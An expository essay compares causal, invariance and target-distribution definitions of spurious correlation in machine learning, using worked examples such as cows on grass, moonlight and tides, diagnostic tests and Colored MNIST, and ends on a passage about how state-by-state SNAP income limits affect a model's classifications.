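# When definitions of a spurious correlation disagree: causal, invariance and target-distribution verdicts on the same cue

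## Three definitions of a spurious cue

In statistics, a spurious correlation is an association between two quantities that arises by coincidence or through some third factor, without one causing the other. In the usual example, the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe fairly well, although adding storks would not add births (Schölkopf et al., 2021, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*). Machine-learning researchers use the term more broadly. A model, meaning a program that learns to predict from examples, picks up whatever associations the examples contain. Researchers call such an association spurious when it is not causal, when it changes from one dataset to the next, or when relying on it makes the model fail in use. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) found very few papers that relied on a formal causal definition.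 The choice of definition often makes no difference, but it can sometimes lead two evaluators to opposite verdicts on the same model and data.

The standard teaching example, which Bell and Wang trace to work by Beery and colleagues in 2018, is a model that sorts photographs into cows and camels. Most photographs show cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so a model trained on them relies on background colour and tends to label a cow on yellow ground as a camel.

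The label is the answer the model has to predict, here the name a human annotator gives the animal in the photograph. A cue is any property of the input, or any recorded variable, that a model can use to predict the label, such as the grass or sand behind the animal, or the animal's body. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a year or a photo library. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. For example, someone could repaint the grass as sand and then give the picture to the annotator. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable's direct causes produce its value. Causal modellers write the label's mechanism as Y := f(PA, U), where Y is the label, PA is its direct causes (its "parents") and U is random noise.

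### A cow on grass

An example with invented numbers lets us apply all three definitions to the same case. Cows and camels are equally common in every setting. The background matches the animal (cow on grass, camel on sand) in 95% of pictures in a photo library and 80% in a set of holiday albums. A developer trains a model to identify the animal, using equal numbers of pictures from each source. A ranch in dry country buys the model. Its cattle mostly stand on bare ground and its camels are kept in an irrigated paddock, so the background matches the animal in only 30% of pictures. The model can also use the animal's body, though distance and dust can obscure it. The body alone identifies the animal correctly in 85% of pictures in all three settings, and its errors are unrelated to the background.

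Under the causal definition, a cue C is spurious if it is correlated with the label but intervening on it would leave the label unchanged:

P(Y | do(C = c)) = P(Y) for every value c, although P(Y | C = c) ≠ P(Y) for some c.

The notation do(C = c) means that somebody set C to c rather than observed that value. Applying the definition requires a causal model, or an experiment that can stand in for one, because passive observation can't show which of two variables causes the other without further assumptions. In the library, 95% of the animals on grass are cows. If somebody chose a grass or sand background for each animal by coin toss, half of those on grass would be cows, because annotators label the animal regardless of the background, so grass is spurious under this definition.

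The invariance definition makes no mention of causes. A cue is spurious, relative to a named set of environments, if the label's distribution given the cue differs between them:

P₁(Y | C = c) ≠ P₂(Y | C = c) for some value c and some pair of environments in the set.

This definition requires only data sorted by environment. An animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.95 in the library and 0.80 in the albums, so grass is spurious relative to that pair of environments.

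The target-distribution definition concerns a single place, the deployment where people will use the model. A cue is spurious, relative to a named deployment, if relying on it as learned in training does worse there than the best predictor without it:

R(f) > min R(g),

where R is the error rate in the deployment, f is the predictor that training produced with the cue available, and g ranges over predictors that do not use the cue. Working this out takes labelled data from the deployment, or at least a defensible guess at its frequencies. In the pooled training pictures the background matches the animal 87.5% of the time, which makes it a stronger cue than the body. When the two disagree, the best-fitting model therefore goes with the background, and its answers are simply those of the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel".

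| Source of photographs | Background matches animal | Error of model trained on both cues | Error of model using the body alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo library (training) | 95% | 5% | 15% |
| Holiday albums (training) | 80% | 20% | 15% |
| Ranch (deployment) | 30% | 70% | 15% |

On the ranch the error is 70%, compared with 15%, so grass is spurious there as well. The relation the model learned fails there, but the background still carries information, because seven in ten animals on grass are camels.

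The three definitions have different origins. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, credits the causal one to a 1954 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, and describes a spurious correlation in Simon's sense as a feature that is informative about the label even though changing the feature would not affect the label. The invariance definition comes mainly from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes every subset of the recorded variables, tests whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments, and keeps only the variables common to every subset that passes. They meant it as a way of finding causes, but later authors use invariance as the definition itself. For example, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) splits the input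 into an invariant part, given which the label has the same distribution in every environment, and a spurious remainder. The third definition uses error on the test distribution, a measure taken from research on transfer learning, where the worry is that what a model learns from one dataset will hurt its performance on another.

### Why agreement was expected

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the link between causes and stability to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, writing in 1943. If the data include every direct cause PA of the label Y, and the label's mechanism is the same in every environment, then P(Y | PA) is also the same in every environment. The proof, which Bühlmann calls trivial, starts by fixing the direct causes at some values pa. The label is then f(pa, U), so its distribution depends only on the function f and the noise U. Intervening on another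 variable changes neither. Intervening on the causes themselves changes how often each combination of values occurs, but not the label's distribution given that combination.

This stability leads to a guarantee about error, which is the main practical reason for caring whether a cue is causal. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version for linear models. Let S be a set of cues for which the label's distribution given S, P(Y | S), is the same in all training environments, and let the label be a linear function of S plus independent noise. The predictor built on S alone then has the lowest possible worst-case squared error across all test distributions that keep P(Y | S) the same, however the remaining cues change.

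The predictor's error is σ² in every member of the family, because only the noise is left over. In one member, all the other cues are pure noise and no predictor can beat σ², so every other predictor has a worst-case error of at least σ². The direct causes qualify as S as long as nobody intervenes on the label. If the family includes interventions of any strength on every variable except the label, the causal predictor is the unique optimum, according to a result reviewed in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023).

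The guarantee can mean giving up accuracy, and a second example from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues shows how much. They add a cue Z = γY + η, which the label helps to cause, and let its strength γ differ between environments. The predictor without Z is at least as good on average when γ averages zero, but it may not be when γ has a nonzero average and varies little. If both noise variances are 1 and γ is 1 everywhere, adding Z halves the squared error, from 1 to 0.5. In an environment where γ is −1, the same predictor has an error of at least 2.5. Whether to leave Z out depends on how likely such environments are. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, note that for linear models and interventions of limited strength, predictors other than the causal one can do better even in the worst case.

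### Do shifts leave most mechanisms alone?

So far the argument covers causes only. For the definitions to agree, non-causes must also be unstable, and no theorem delivers that. The usual support is a hypothesis that Schölkopf and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift. The joint distribution of the variables in a system factors into one term per mechanism:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ).

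Any change in the distribution requires a change in at least one of these terms. The hypothesis is that small changes usually come from only a few of them. Their example compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs between them, but altitude lowers temperature through the same physics in both, so P(temperature | altitude) stays roughly the same. If the data were factored the other way, into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), both terms would change.

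The same reasoning applies to the cow. P(name | body) depends on one mechanism, the annotator's labelling. P(name | grass) also depends on where each animal lives, what the ground looks like there and which places photographers visit, so a change in any of these can change it. A correlation that depends on several mechanisms can break in more ways. Eisenstein uses sparse shift in this way to argue that non-causal features are inherently unlikely to be robust. He also claims that, in language, frequencies change between domains more readily than categorical facts do. For example, the share of pizza reviews that are favourable can differ between websites, while "delicious" remains praise. He bases this claim on earlier linguistic work and offers no measurements of his own.

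*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses a toy ball track to give a reason to expect the asymmetry. A child picks the ball's starting point, and a light barrier measures its speed. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes the distribution of the cause but not the track's mechanism. Changing the distribution of speeds while keeping P(starting point | speed) fixed would require both a different child and a remounted light barrier, with the two changes tuned to cancel exactly. Such a coincidence is possible but unlikely.

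All this makes sparse shift plausible but does not establish it. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) points out that learning is impossible if distributions can change arbitrarily, so some restriction on how they change is necessary. That restriction need not be sparsity. Applied work can take sparsity as a premise. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which models social surveys, starts from a prior under which any given mechanism has a small chance of shifting in a new domain.

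Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, think many real shifts are of the opposite kind. When several teams repeat a study from the same protocol, their data differ through a great many small unintended errors that touch every part of the distribution. Under their model the average label given a cue moves too. For a range A of cue values, the variance of that movement is proportional to

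Var(Y | C in A) / P(C in A),

so the relation moves most where the label is noisy and where the cue's values are rare. Nothing in the formula exempts causes. If shifts are like this, there may be no stable set of cues to find, and the invariance definition, taken literally, makes nearly every informative cue spurious once the samples are large enough to reveal the drift.

Their evidence comes from gene-expression data on 44 human tissues. They drew 1,000 random pairs of genes and compared the pairs' covariances between tissues. For some pairs of tissues the values fell near a line (an R² of 0.708 in one case), and for others they did not (0.017). Their model implies this pattern, and they say existing models of distribution shift do not. I don't think this refutes sparse shift, which concerns small changes, because the difference between brain and muscle is large. Covariances without a causal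 graph also cannot show how many mechanisms changed. The result is still a reason not to treat sparsity as the default.

### Two conditions and some open choices

Even when shifts are sparse, the argument that the definitions agree holds only if the data record all direct causes of the label and the mechanism that generates the label stays fixed.

An unrecorded cause can make a real cause look unstable. Suppose that in every county, crops fail on 80% of drought-stricken farms with a certain pest and 40% of those without it, but nobody records the pest. In a county where half of these farms have the pest, drought goes with failure 60% of the time. Where a tenth have it, the figure is 44%, even though the mechanism is the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the general point that an invariant mechanism need not give an invariant best predictor when relevant causes are unrecorded.

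The problem is worse when the missing variable is a hidden common cause of the cue and the label. In observational data, the cue's value then carries information about the hidden variable, but it no longer does when someone sets the cue from outside. Christiansen and colleagues state formally that an intervention on the cues X leaves P(Y | X, H) unchanged, where H is the hidden variable, but may change P(Y | X). Bühlmann considers hidden common causes perhaps the most prominent way for the assumptions to fail. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes to them the results of recent tests in which models did better on new distributions with all the available variables than with the causal ones alone.

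The cow example met the recording condition only roughly. The grassy background helped in training only because distance and dust kept the model from detecting the cow's body perfectly.

The mechanism that produces the label may not stay fixed across environments. Suppose the annotators of a second photo library label any animal with a hump "camel". Zebu cattle change their label there, so the animal's body, which everyone would count as a cause of the label, now has a different relation to it. When an environment acts directly on the label in this way, invariant causal prediction will, given enough data and a standard technical assumption, find no set of cues that passes its invariance test, and so will identify no causes.

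Each definition also leaves its user a choice. Under the causal definition, the choice is whether to count total or direct effects. For example, altitude affects snowfall through temperature, so moving a weather station higher changes its snowfall. If temperature is the only route, moving the station while holding temperature fixed leaves snowfall the same. The formula given earlier concerns total effects. Eisenstein's formula, P(Y | do(X₁ = x), X₂, X₃), also conditions on the rest of the sentence, which brings it closer to a direct effect. The choice matters for whether the definitions agree, because the stability result is about direct causes, and Peters and colleagues warn that a set of indirect causes may not give invariant predictions.

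The invariance definition requires the user to name the environments. If they do not differ, no cue can fail, so grass would pass a comparison between two random halves of the same photo library. The user must also choose which conditional distribution to compare. In the crop example, drought fails on its own but passes together with the pest. Several sets of cues may pass at once, and *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows by a counterexample that the largest stable set does not always have the best worst-case performance.

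The target-distribution definition does not specify a deployment, so its verdict on a cue can depend on where the model is used. On more pictures from the photo library, the cow model's error is 5%, against 15% for a model that uses the body alone, so grass is not spurious there under this definition. It is still spurious under the other two, because repainting the background would not change any label and the relationship between grass and label still differs between the two training sources. With these numbers, grass becomes spurious under the target-distribution definition when the match rate falls below 85%.

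## Cues that are stable without being causes

The brightness of the night sky can help forecast the tide. Bell and Wang give this as an example of a correlation with a common cause, because the phase of the moon determines both how much light reaches the ground at night and how far the sea rises and falls. Tides are largest around the full and new moons and smallest around the half moons, so very bright and very dark nights both go with large tides. Floodlighting a beach would make the night brighter without changing the tide.

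In an invented example, a quarter of nights on a coast with clear skies are bright, a quarter are dark and half are in between. Every bright or dark night has a large tide, meaning one above that coast's average, and every in-between night has a small one. A model given only a light reading can then predict without error whether the tide will be large or small, on any clear coast and in any year.

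Moonlight is spurious under the causal definition, because if somebody set the light level at random, half of the bright nights would have large tides, the same share as nights in general. It is not spurious under the invariance definition relative to any set of clear coasts, because bright nights have large tides on all of them. It is also not spurious under the target-distribution definition if the model is deployed on another clear coast. The model makes no errors there, while a forecaster with no light reading would be wrong half the time. Bell and Wang likewise call the relation technically spurious but expect a model built on it to do reasonably well.

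Hidden common causes often make a relation unstable, but the moon keeps this one stable because its effects on the light and the water do not change from one coast to another. Bell and Wang also show a correlation between the moon's phase and air pollution that arose by chance in one sample and disappeared in the next, so it is spurious under both the causal and the invariance definitions.

Image data can contain stable non-causes with more mundane origins. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) lists shared acquisition processes, background patterns and traces of preprocessing. For example, if one agency supplied the cow pictures for every photo library and put a faint watermark on them, the watermark would correlate with the label "cow" in every library, so comparing the libraries would not reveal that it isn't a cause.

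### A medical test in two clinics

A disease can cause a positive test result, so the result is an effect of the label. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and 90% of healthy patients (its specificity). It is used at two clinics, where half of the patients are ill at one and a tenth are ill at the other.

| Per 1,000 patients | Half are ill | A tenth are ill |
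|---|---|---|
| Ill patients who test positive | 450 | 90 |
| Healthy patients who test positive | 50 | 90 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 10% | 1.2% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1) in both clinics, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1. Doctors at the two clinics should therefore draw different predictions from the same result, even though the mechanism linking illness to the test result is the same in both.

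In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) give medicine as a typical setting for this problem, since doctors predict conditions from both causes and symptoms. In their model, the mechanism by which a condition produces a symptom stays the same across hospitals, but the inference from symptom to condition may not.

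The same thing happens with continuous quantities, and the instability can be hard to see in the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, work through a chain in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1,

where X₁ also has variance σ². The rule that produces X₂ never changes. The best linear prediction of Y from X₂ alone is X₂ multiplied by σ²/(σ² + ½), which depends on the environment. For training environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the multiplier is 0.95 and 0.98, which an analyst might take for the same number. In an environment with σ² = 0.1 it would be 0.17.

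Whether the test result is stable depends on which conditional distribution must match across the clinics. The invariance definition compares P(Y | C), and by that standard the test is spurious relative to the two clinics. Arjovsky and colleagues compare the same distribution, or at least its average. Cheng and Li describe a common criterion that instead requires P(C | Y), the distribution of the cue given the label, to match. The test meets this criterion because 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients test positive in both clinics.

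Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define spurious correlations in words as relationships prone to change between training and test data, but their formal model is narrower. It fixes the proportion of each label and lets only P(C | Y), the distribution of the cue given the label, vary. A diagnostic test with constant sensitivity and specificity therefore never becomes spurious in this model, and the model does not cover changes in the share of patients who are ill.

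The choice matters much less if each label's frequency is the same everywhere, as it was for cows and camels in the photo example. A cue with a stable P(C | Y) then has a stable P(Y | C) too, and the converse also holds for an informative cue with two values. Otherwise the two criteria can favour opposite kinds of cue. For example, a poison might make 80% of those who swallow it ill, in towns where 10% of everyone else is ill anyway. P(ill | swallowed) is 80% whether half the town or a tenth of it swallowed the poison, but P(swallowed | ill) is 89% in the first case and 47% in the second. A developer who requires a stable P(C | Y) would therefore keep the medical test and discard the poison, while one who requires a stable P(Y | C) would do the reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that when inputs are discrete and only their frequencies change, matching P(C | Y) almost always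 rules out every informative representation, including those whose relation to the label is perfectly stable.

Some methods for adapting a model to new data match a third distribution, the overall frequency of the cue, P(C). The test fails that comparison as well, because half the patients test positive in one clinic and 18% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues object to such matching with a case in which half of the labels are 1 in the training data and nine-tenths are 1 in the deployment. A model forced to give the answer 1 equally often in both cannot be right about more than 60% of the deployment data. (They put the ceiling at 20%, which appears to be a slip.)

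Under the causal definition, the test is spurious in every clinic, because changing the result on a patient's form does not change whether the patient is ill. This is an odd verdict on good diagnostic evidence. The target-distribution definition gives a less odd one, which depends on how common the illness is. The rule learned in training, "positive means ill", has an error rate of 10% however many patients are ill. Without the test, a doctor in a clinic where illness is uncommon can do no better than call everyone healthy, and the error rate is then the share of patients who are ill. If 10% are ill, the two error rates are equal, so the test is not spurious. In a screening programme where 5% are ill, the learned rule has twice the error rate of calling everyone healthy, so the test is spurious.

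Error rates give equal weight to a missed illness and a false alarm, which few doctors would accept. The failure is also easy to repair. In the screening programme, a positive result still raises the chance of disease from 5% to 32%, which a developer can calculate from the fixed factor of nine and the new share of ill patients. This correction doesn't work for a cue with an unstable P(C | Y), because the factor itself has changed.

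### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to show how a model could discard an unstable cue. It uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped that label in 25% of cases to produce the final label. They then coloured each image red or green to match the final label, with a mismatch rate that depended on the environment.

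The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour is assigned based on the label, so it is an effect of the label, and repainting an image would not change its label.

Colour is spurious here under all three definitions. Its relation to the label differs between the two training environments, and in the test environment a rule based on colour would be wrong 90% of the time, compared with 25% for a rule based on shape. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on pooled data from the two training environments. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment.

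Invariant risk minimization is a method for learning a representation of the image for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. It reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where a network given only grey images scored 73.0%.

Suppose instead that colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in both training environments. The label is generated as before, so colour still has no effect on it. The probability of the label given the colour is the same in both environments, so colour counts as invariant. Colour is also the better predictor, with an error rate of 10% against 25% for shape.

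Even when a model can use both cues, the best-fitting one predicts from colour whenever colour and shape disagree. They disagree in 30% of images, and colour is right in three-quarters of those. In a deployment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, predicting this way is the most accurate choice, so colour is not spurious under the target-distribution definition. It becomes spurious under that definition once the rate of agreement falls below 75%, but the causal verdict is the same at every rate.

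With these settings, the two environments differ no more than two random halves of one photo library would. A small difference would be enough in principle, but it might be hard to detect. If colour agreed with the label in 90% of images from one source and 89% from the other, an analyst would need about 7,500 images from each for the gap to be twice its standard error.

Salaudeen and Koyejo distinguish domain-invariant representations from domain-general ones. A representation is domain-invariant if its relation to the label is the same in all the observed environments, and domain-general if it is the same in every environment that the causal system could generate. Colour at 90% in both observed environments is domain-invariant but not domain-general. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that their own method has trouble when the label's effects are enough by themselves to give an invariant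 predictor, because it may then select those effects instead of the causes. They also prove that an incomplete set of causes can be domain-invariant and still fail later, when one of the missing causes shifts.

### One dataset, two causal histories

Developers often have a dataset assembled from several sources, with no record of which source each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the invariant cue cannot then be identified from the data alone. The paper describes two ways of generating the same coloured digits, with each digit simplified to one bit for shape and one for colour.

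In one history, shape causes the label and agrees with it 75% of the time. Colour is an effect of the label and agrees with it in 80% of images from one source and 90% from the other. In the alternative history, colour causes the label and agrees with it 85% of the time. Shape is an effect of the label and agrees with it in 80% of images from one source and 70% from the other.

Pooling the two sources in equal parts makes the two histories indistinguishable. In each, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the pooled images and colour in 85%, and the two cues are independent given the label. Both cues therefore agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images, shape alone in 11.25%, colour alone in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data cannot distinguish the histories, even though colour is spurious in one and shape in the other. Lin and colleagues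 prove that for any pooled distribution of the kind they study, some other causal history produces the same data with a different set of invariant cues.

They tested this with a reversed version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the cause. The accuracies below are from each version's test environment, where the effect agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Sources marked in the data? | Original version | Reversed version |
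|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives extra weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. Environment inference trains an ordinary model, uses its behaviour to guess how to divide the data into environments, and then trains for invariance across them. Environment inference did well on the original benchmark because the ordinary model relies on colour, which is the unstable cue there. When colour was the stable cue, the same procedure discarded it. Its success on the original benchmark was therefore evidence that the benchmark fit its built-in assumption that an ordinary model relies on the unstable cue, not that it could discover which cue was stable.

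Lin and colleagues give conditions under which a method can identify the invariant cues using additional information instead of a full record of sources. A time stamp or a location, for example, can help to reconstruct the environments. The additional information must contain some evidence of how the sources differ, which the images and labels alone don't provide.

### When the objective is weaker than the definition

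Even when training data is labeled by source and the sources differ, a method can miss the intended invariance. Ideal invariant risk minimization is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues trained their networks with an approximation that multiplies the model's output by a number w and adds a penalty if moving w slightly away from 1 would reduce the error in any training environment.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) examined this approximation on a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, in which shape, colour and label each take the value +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is both the stable cue and the stronger one, so this should be an easy case.

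With squared error, the penalty vanishes when the average of (f − Y) × f is zero in each environment, where f is the model's output. Write a for the output when shape and colour both point to +1, and b for the output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite images. If colour is wrong with probability β, the condition becomes

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

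Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it for every β. The equation has four such solutions. One is a = b = 0, a model that has learned nothing, and another is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. The other two have a + b = 1.25 and still depend on colour, and one of them, a = 0.956 with b = 0.294, has the lowest training error of the four.

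That solution satisfies the condition because the condition constrains only a weighted average in each environment, whereas real invariance requires the output to be correct for each kind of image. Where colour is wrong 20% of the time, the correct values are 0.946 when the cues agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The model is slightly overconfident on the larger group of images and heavily underconfident on the smaller, and these errors cancel in the average. Kamath and colleagues calculated the resulting losses, measured as half the squared error.

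| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% (training) | Colour wrong 25% (training) | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical invariance objective | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical objective does worse than ordinary training in the test environment. All three informative predictors follow shape when they have to give a yes-or-no answer, so they make the same errors and differ only in their confidence. Adding training environments does not help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. The ideal objective would succeed, because under the exact definition any two distinct environments from this family are enough to determine which predictors are invariant.

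Experiments with neural networks partly confirmed this. On the original Colored MNIST, the practical objective clearly beat ordinary training. On a version with the troublesome settings, the two had about the same test loss. The calculation had predicted that the objective would do worse there, but in the main experiment it did not.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) reports a related failure in a broader class of models, where a solution that uses only unstable cues can, under mild conditions, satisfy the objective and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

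Finite samples create the opposite problem, because sampling noise makes every correlation differ a little between datasets. Kamath and colleagues therefore expect that requiring exact invariance would usually rule out every informative predictor. To imitate such noise, they changed the error rates in three training environments by half a percentage point or less, and the strict version of the practical objective then produced a predictor that always outputs 0. A usable method has to tolerate small differences, so it can also accept a bad cue whose correlation varies only slightly.

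### Would more varied environments expose the cue?

A defender of the invariance definition can reply that colour passed at 90% and 90% only because the training sources were too alike. This is correct for colour, since it would fail if the developer added any third source with a clearly different rate of agreement. The developer could make one in minutes by colouring the digits at random.

How varied the training environments must be depends on how environments can differ. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that an invariance found in training extends to all environments if the training environments are sufficiently diverse, but the number their theorem requires grows with the size of the input. Kamath and colleagues consider environments indexed by a number θ between 0 and 1. If the only assumption is that the data distribution changes continuously with θ, a cue can be invariant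 in every environment with θ below ¼ but stop being invariant at higher values, and even infinitely many training environments below ¼ would not reveal the change.

If the distribution is instead an analytic function of θ, its behaviour on any short stretch fixes its behaviour everywhere. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments then suffice under the ideal definition. The two-bit digits satisfy the analyticity condition. A developer can only assume that hospitals or photo libraries do too, because the training environments alone aren't enough to check it.

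Cheng and Li supplement invariance with interventions on the model. They divide its internal representation of an image into segments, overwrite one segment with values from other images, and check whether the model still answers correctly. They also test the model with that segment kept and the rest replaced. A segment counts as causally effective if the model answers correctly when the segment is kept and incorrectly when it is overwritten. They report consistent gains in accuracy on unseen domains.

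However, this procedure would not expose colour in the example with 90% agreement. Suppose a model relies entirely on colour and has a segment that encodes it. Keeping that segment and scrambling everything else leaves 90% of answers correct, while overwriting it with random colours reduces accuracy to 50%, so colour scores well on both tests. The procedure measures how the model's answers depend on a cue, whereas the causal definition is about whether changing the cue would change the label.

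Moonlight is a harder case for the defender of invariance. Adding more clear coasts or more years doesn't help, because the moon governs both the light and the tide in all of them. Adding a coast where clouds affect the light but not the tide would help. Suppose half of all nights on that coast are overcast, regardless of the moon's phase, and an overcast night always gives a dark reading. Dark readings then come from new moons under clear skies (12.5% of nights) and from overcast nights of every phase (50%). Only 60% of these readings coincide with a large tide, compared with 100% on the clear coast. The light reading is therefore spurious under the invariance definition, relative to a set containing both coasts.

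The reading is still worth using on the cloudy coast. The model trained under clear skies forecasts a large tide after every dark reading, so it is wrong on overcast nights around the half moons, which are 25% of all nights. A forecaster without the reading would be wrong on 50%. With more varied environments, the invariance verdict now agrees with the causal one but no longer agrees with the target-distribution verdict.

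If a developer measured moonlight above the clouds, no ordinary change of place or date would break its relation to the tides. But Arjovsky and colleagues allow the full set of environments to include hypothetical ones, and mention switching off the Sun as an example. Moonlight is reflected sunlight, so if the Sun stopped shining but kept its gravity, every night would be dark, yet half would still have large tides. Moonlight is therefore spurious relative to a set that includes this environment.

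The reply now covers the moonlight case, but it makes the invariance definition redundant. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. A valid intervention leaves the label's average response to its causes unchanged and keeps the label's noise within bounds. Over a set that large, invariance gives the same verdict as a causal definition concerned with direct effects. Nobody can collect data under a dark Sun, so the verdict on moonlight depends on already knowing from astronomy that moonlight doesn't move the sea, rather than on comparing datasets.

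Neither moonlight measured above the clouds nor colour at a constant 90% causes the label, but each predicts it equally well in every environment a developer can sample. Moonlight still deserves more trust, because its relation to the tide would change only if the moon's orbit did, whereas the 90% is a program setting that the next person to prepare a dataset may choose differently.

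## A cause whose effect differs by state: income and food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies use a household's income to decide whether it qualifies. If the label is whether a household receives SNAP, income is a cause of the label, unlike moonlight or the colour of a digit. But the income limit differs between states, so a household can qualify in one state and not in another with the same income.

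The programme measures a household's income both before deductions (gross income) and after deductions for things like work expenses, childcare and high rent (net income). Under the ordinary federal rules, gross income can be at most 130% of the federal poverty level, which depends on household size, and net income at most 100%. *SNAP* (2026), a US Department of Agriculture memo, lists these limits as $2,960 and $2,277 a month for three people in the 48 contiguous states from October 2026 to September 2027.

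States can raise the gross limit to as much as 200% through broad-based categorical eligibility. The state uses money from Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main federal welfare grant, to offer households a benefit or service, which can be as small as a pamphlet. A household that qualifies for it does not have to meet SNAP's usual income and asset limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026), 43 states, the District of Columbia and two territories used the policy in June 2026. Of these 46, 29 had a limit of 200% and eight had kept 130%.

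The differences between states may not last. AP (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the department proposed a rule under which a pamphlet or similar service would no longer be enough to qualify a household. Households could still qualify under the ordinary rules, but the department estimates that 6.3 million people could lose eligibility by fiscal year 2029. The rule is not final, and the department invited comments until 10 December.

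### One household in Ohio and Pennsylvania

The June 2026 chart in USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026) lists a gross income limit of 130% of the poverty level for Ohio and 200% for Pennsylvania, with no asset limit in either state under this policy. An example family of two parents and a young child lives on wages of $3,415 a month, about 150% of the poverty level, and spends $1,600 a month on rent and utilities. Nobody in the family is disabled or aged 60 or over.

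In Ohio the family is over the gross income limit by $455 and does not qualify. In Pennsylvania the limit for three people is about $4,554, so the agency calculates a benefit.

| Step | Monthly amount |
|---|---|
| Gross income, all from wages | $3,415.00 |
| Less 20% of earnings | −$683.00 |
| Less the standard deduction | −$217.00 |
| Less housing costs above half of what remains | −$342.50 |
| Net income | $2,172.50 |

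The maximum benefit for three people is $808 a month. The programme subtracts the 30% of net income that a family is expected to spend on food, which is $652 here, so the family in Pennsylvania receives $156 a month. Its net income is also below the federal net-income limit of $2,277, so only the gross-income test disqualifies the same family in Ohio.

The example isolates the gross income test, but SNAP has several others. If one of the parents were disabled, the gross limit would not apply, and the family could qualify in Ohio under the ordinary rules if it had no more than $4,750 in countable assets. Most able-bodied adults under 65 with no child under 14 can receive only three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train for 20 hours a week. Many immigrants and most college students cannot qualify at all. Passing Pennsylvania's gross income test does not guarantee a payment.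 If the family's $3,415 came from unemployment benefits and its housing were cheap, its net income would be $3,198. Thirty percent of that is more than the maximum benefit, so the family would get nothing.

### Which households the model misclassifies

Suppose that a household receives SNAP if and only if its income is below its state's gross limit, and that the two states have the same distribution of incomes. A model trained to predict SNAP receipt from income in one state learns that state's limit. The household counts below are invented.

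| Gross income, as a share of the poverty level | Households per 1,000 | Ohio | Pennsylvania | Ohio model in Pennsylvania | Pennsylvania model in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 130% | 200 | Receive | Receive | Correct | Correct |
| Above 130%, up to 200% | 150 | Do not receive | Receive | Misses them all | Wrongly includes them all |
| Above 200% | 650 | Do not receive | Do not receive | Correct | Correct |

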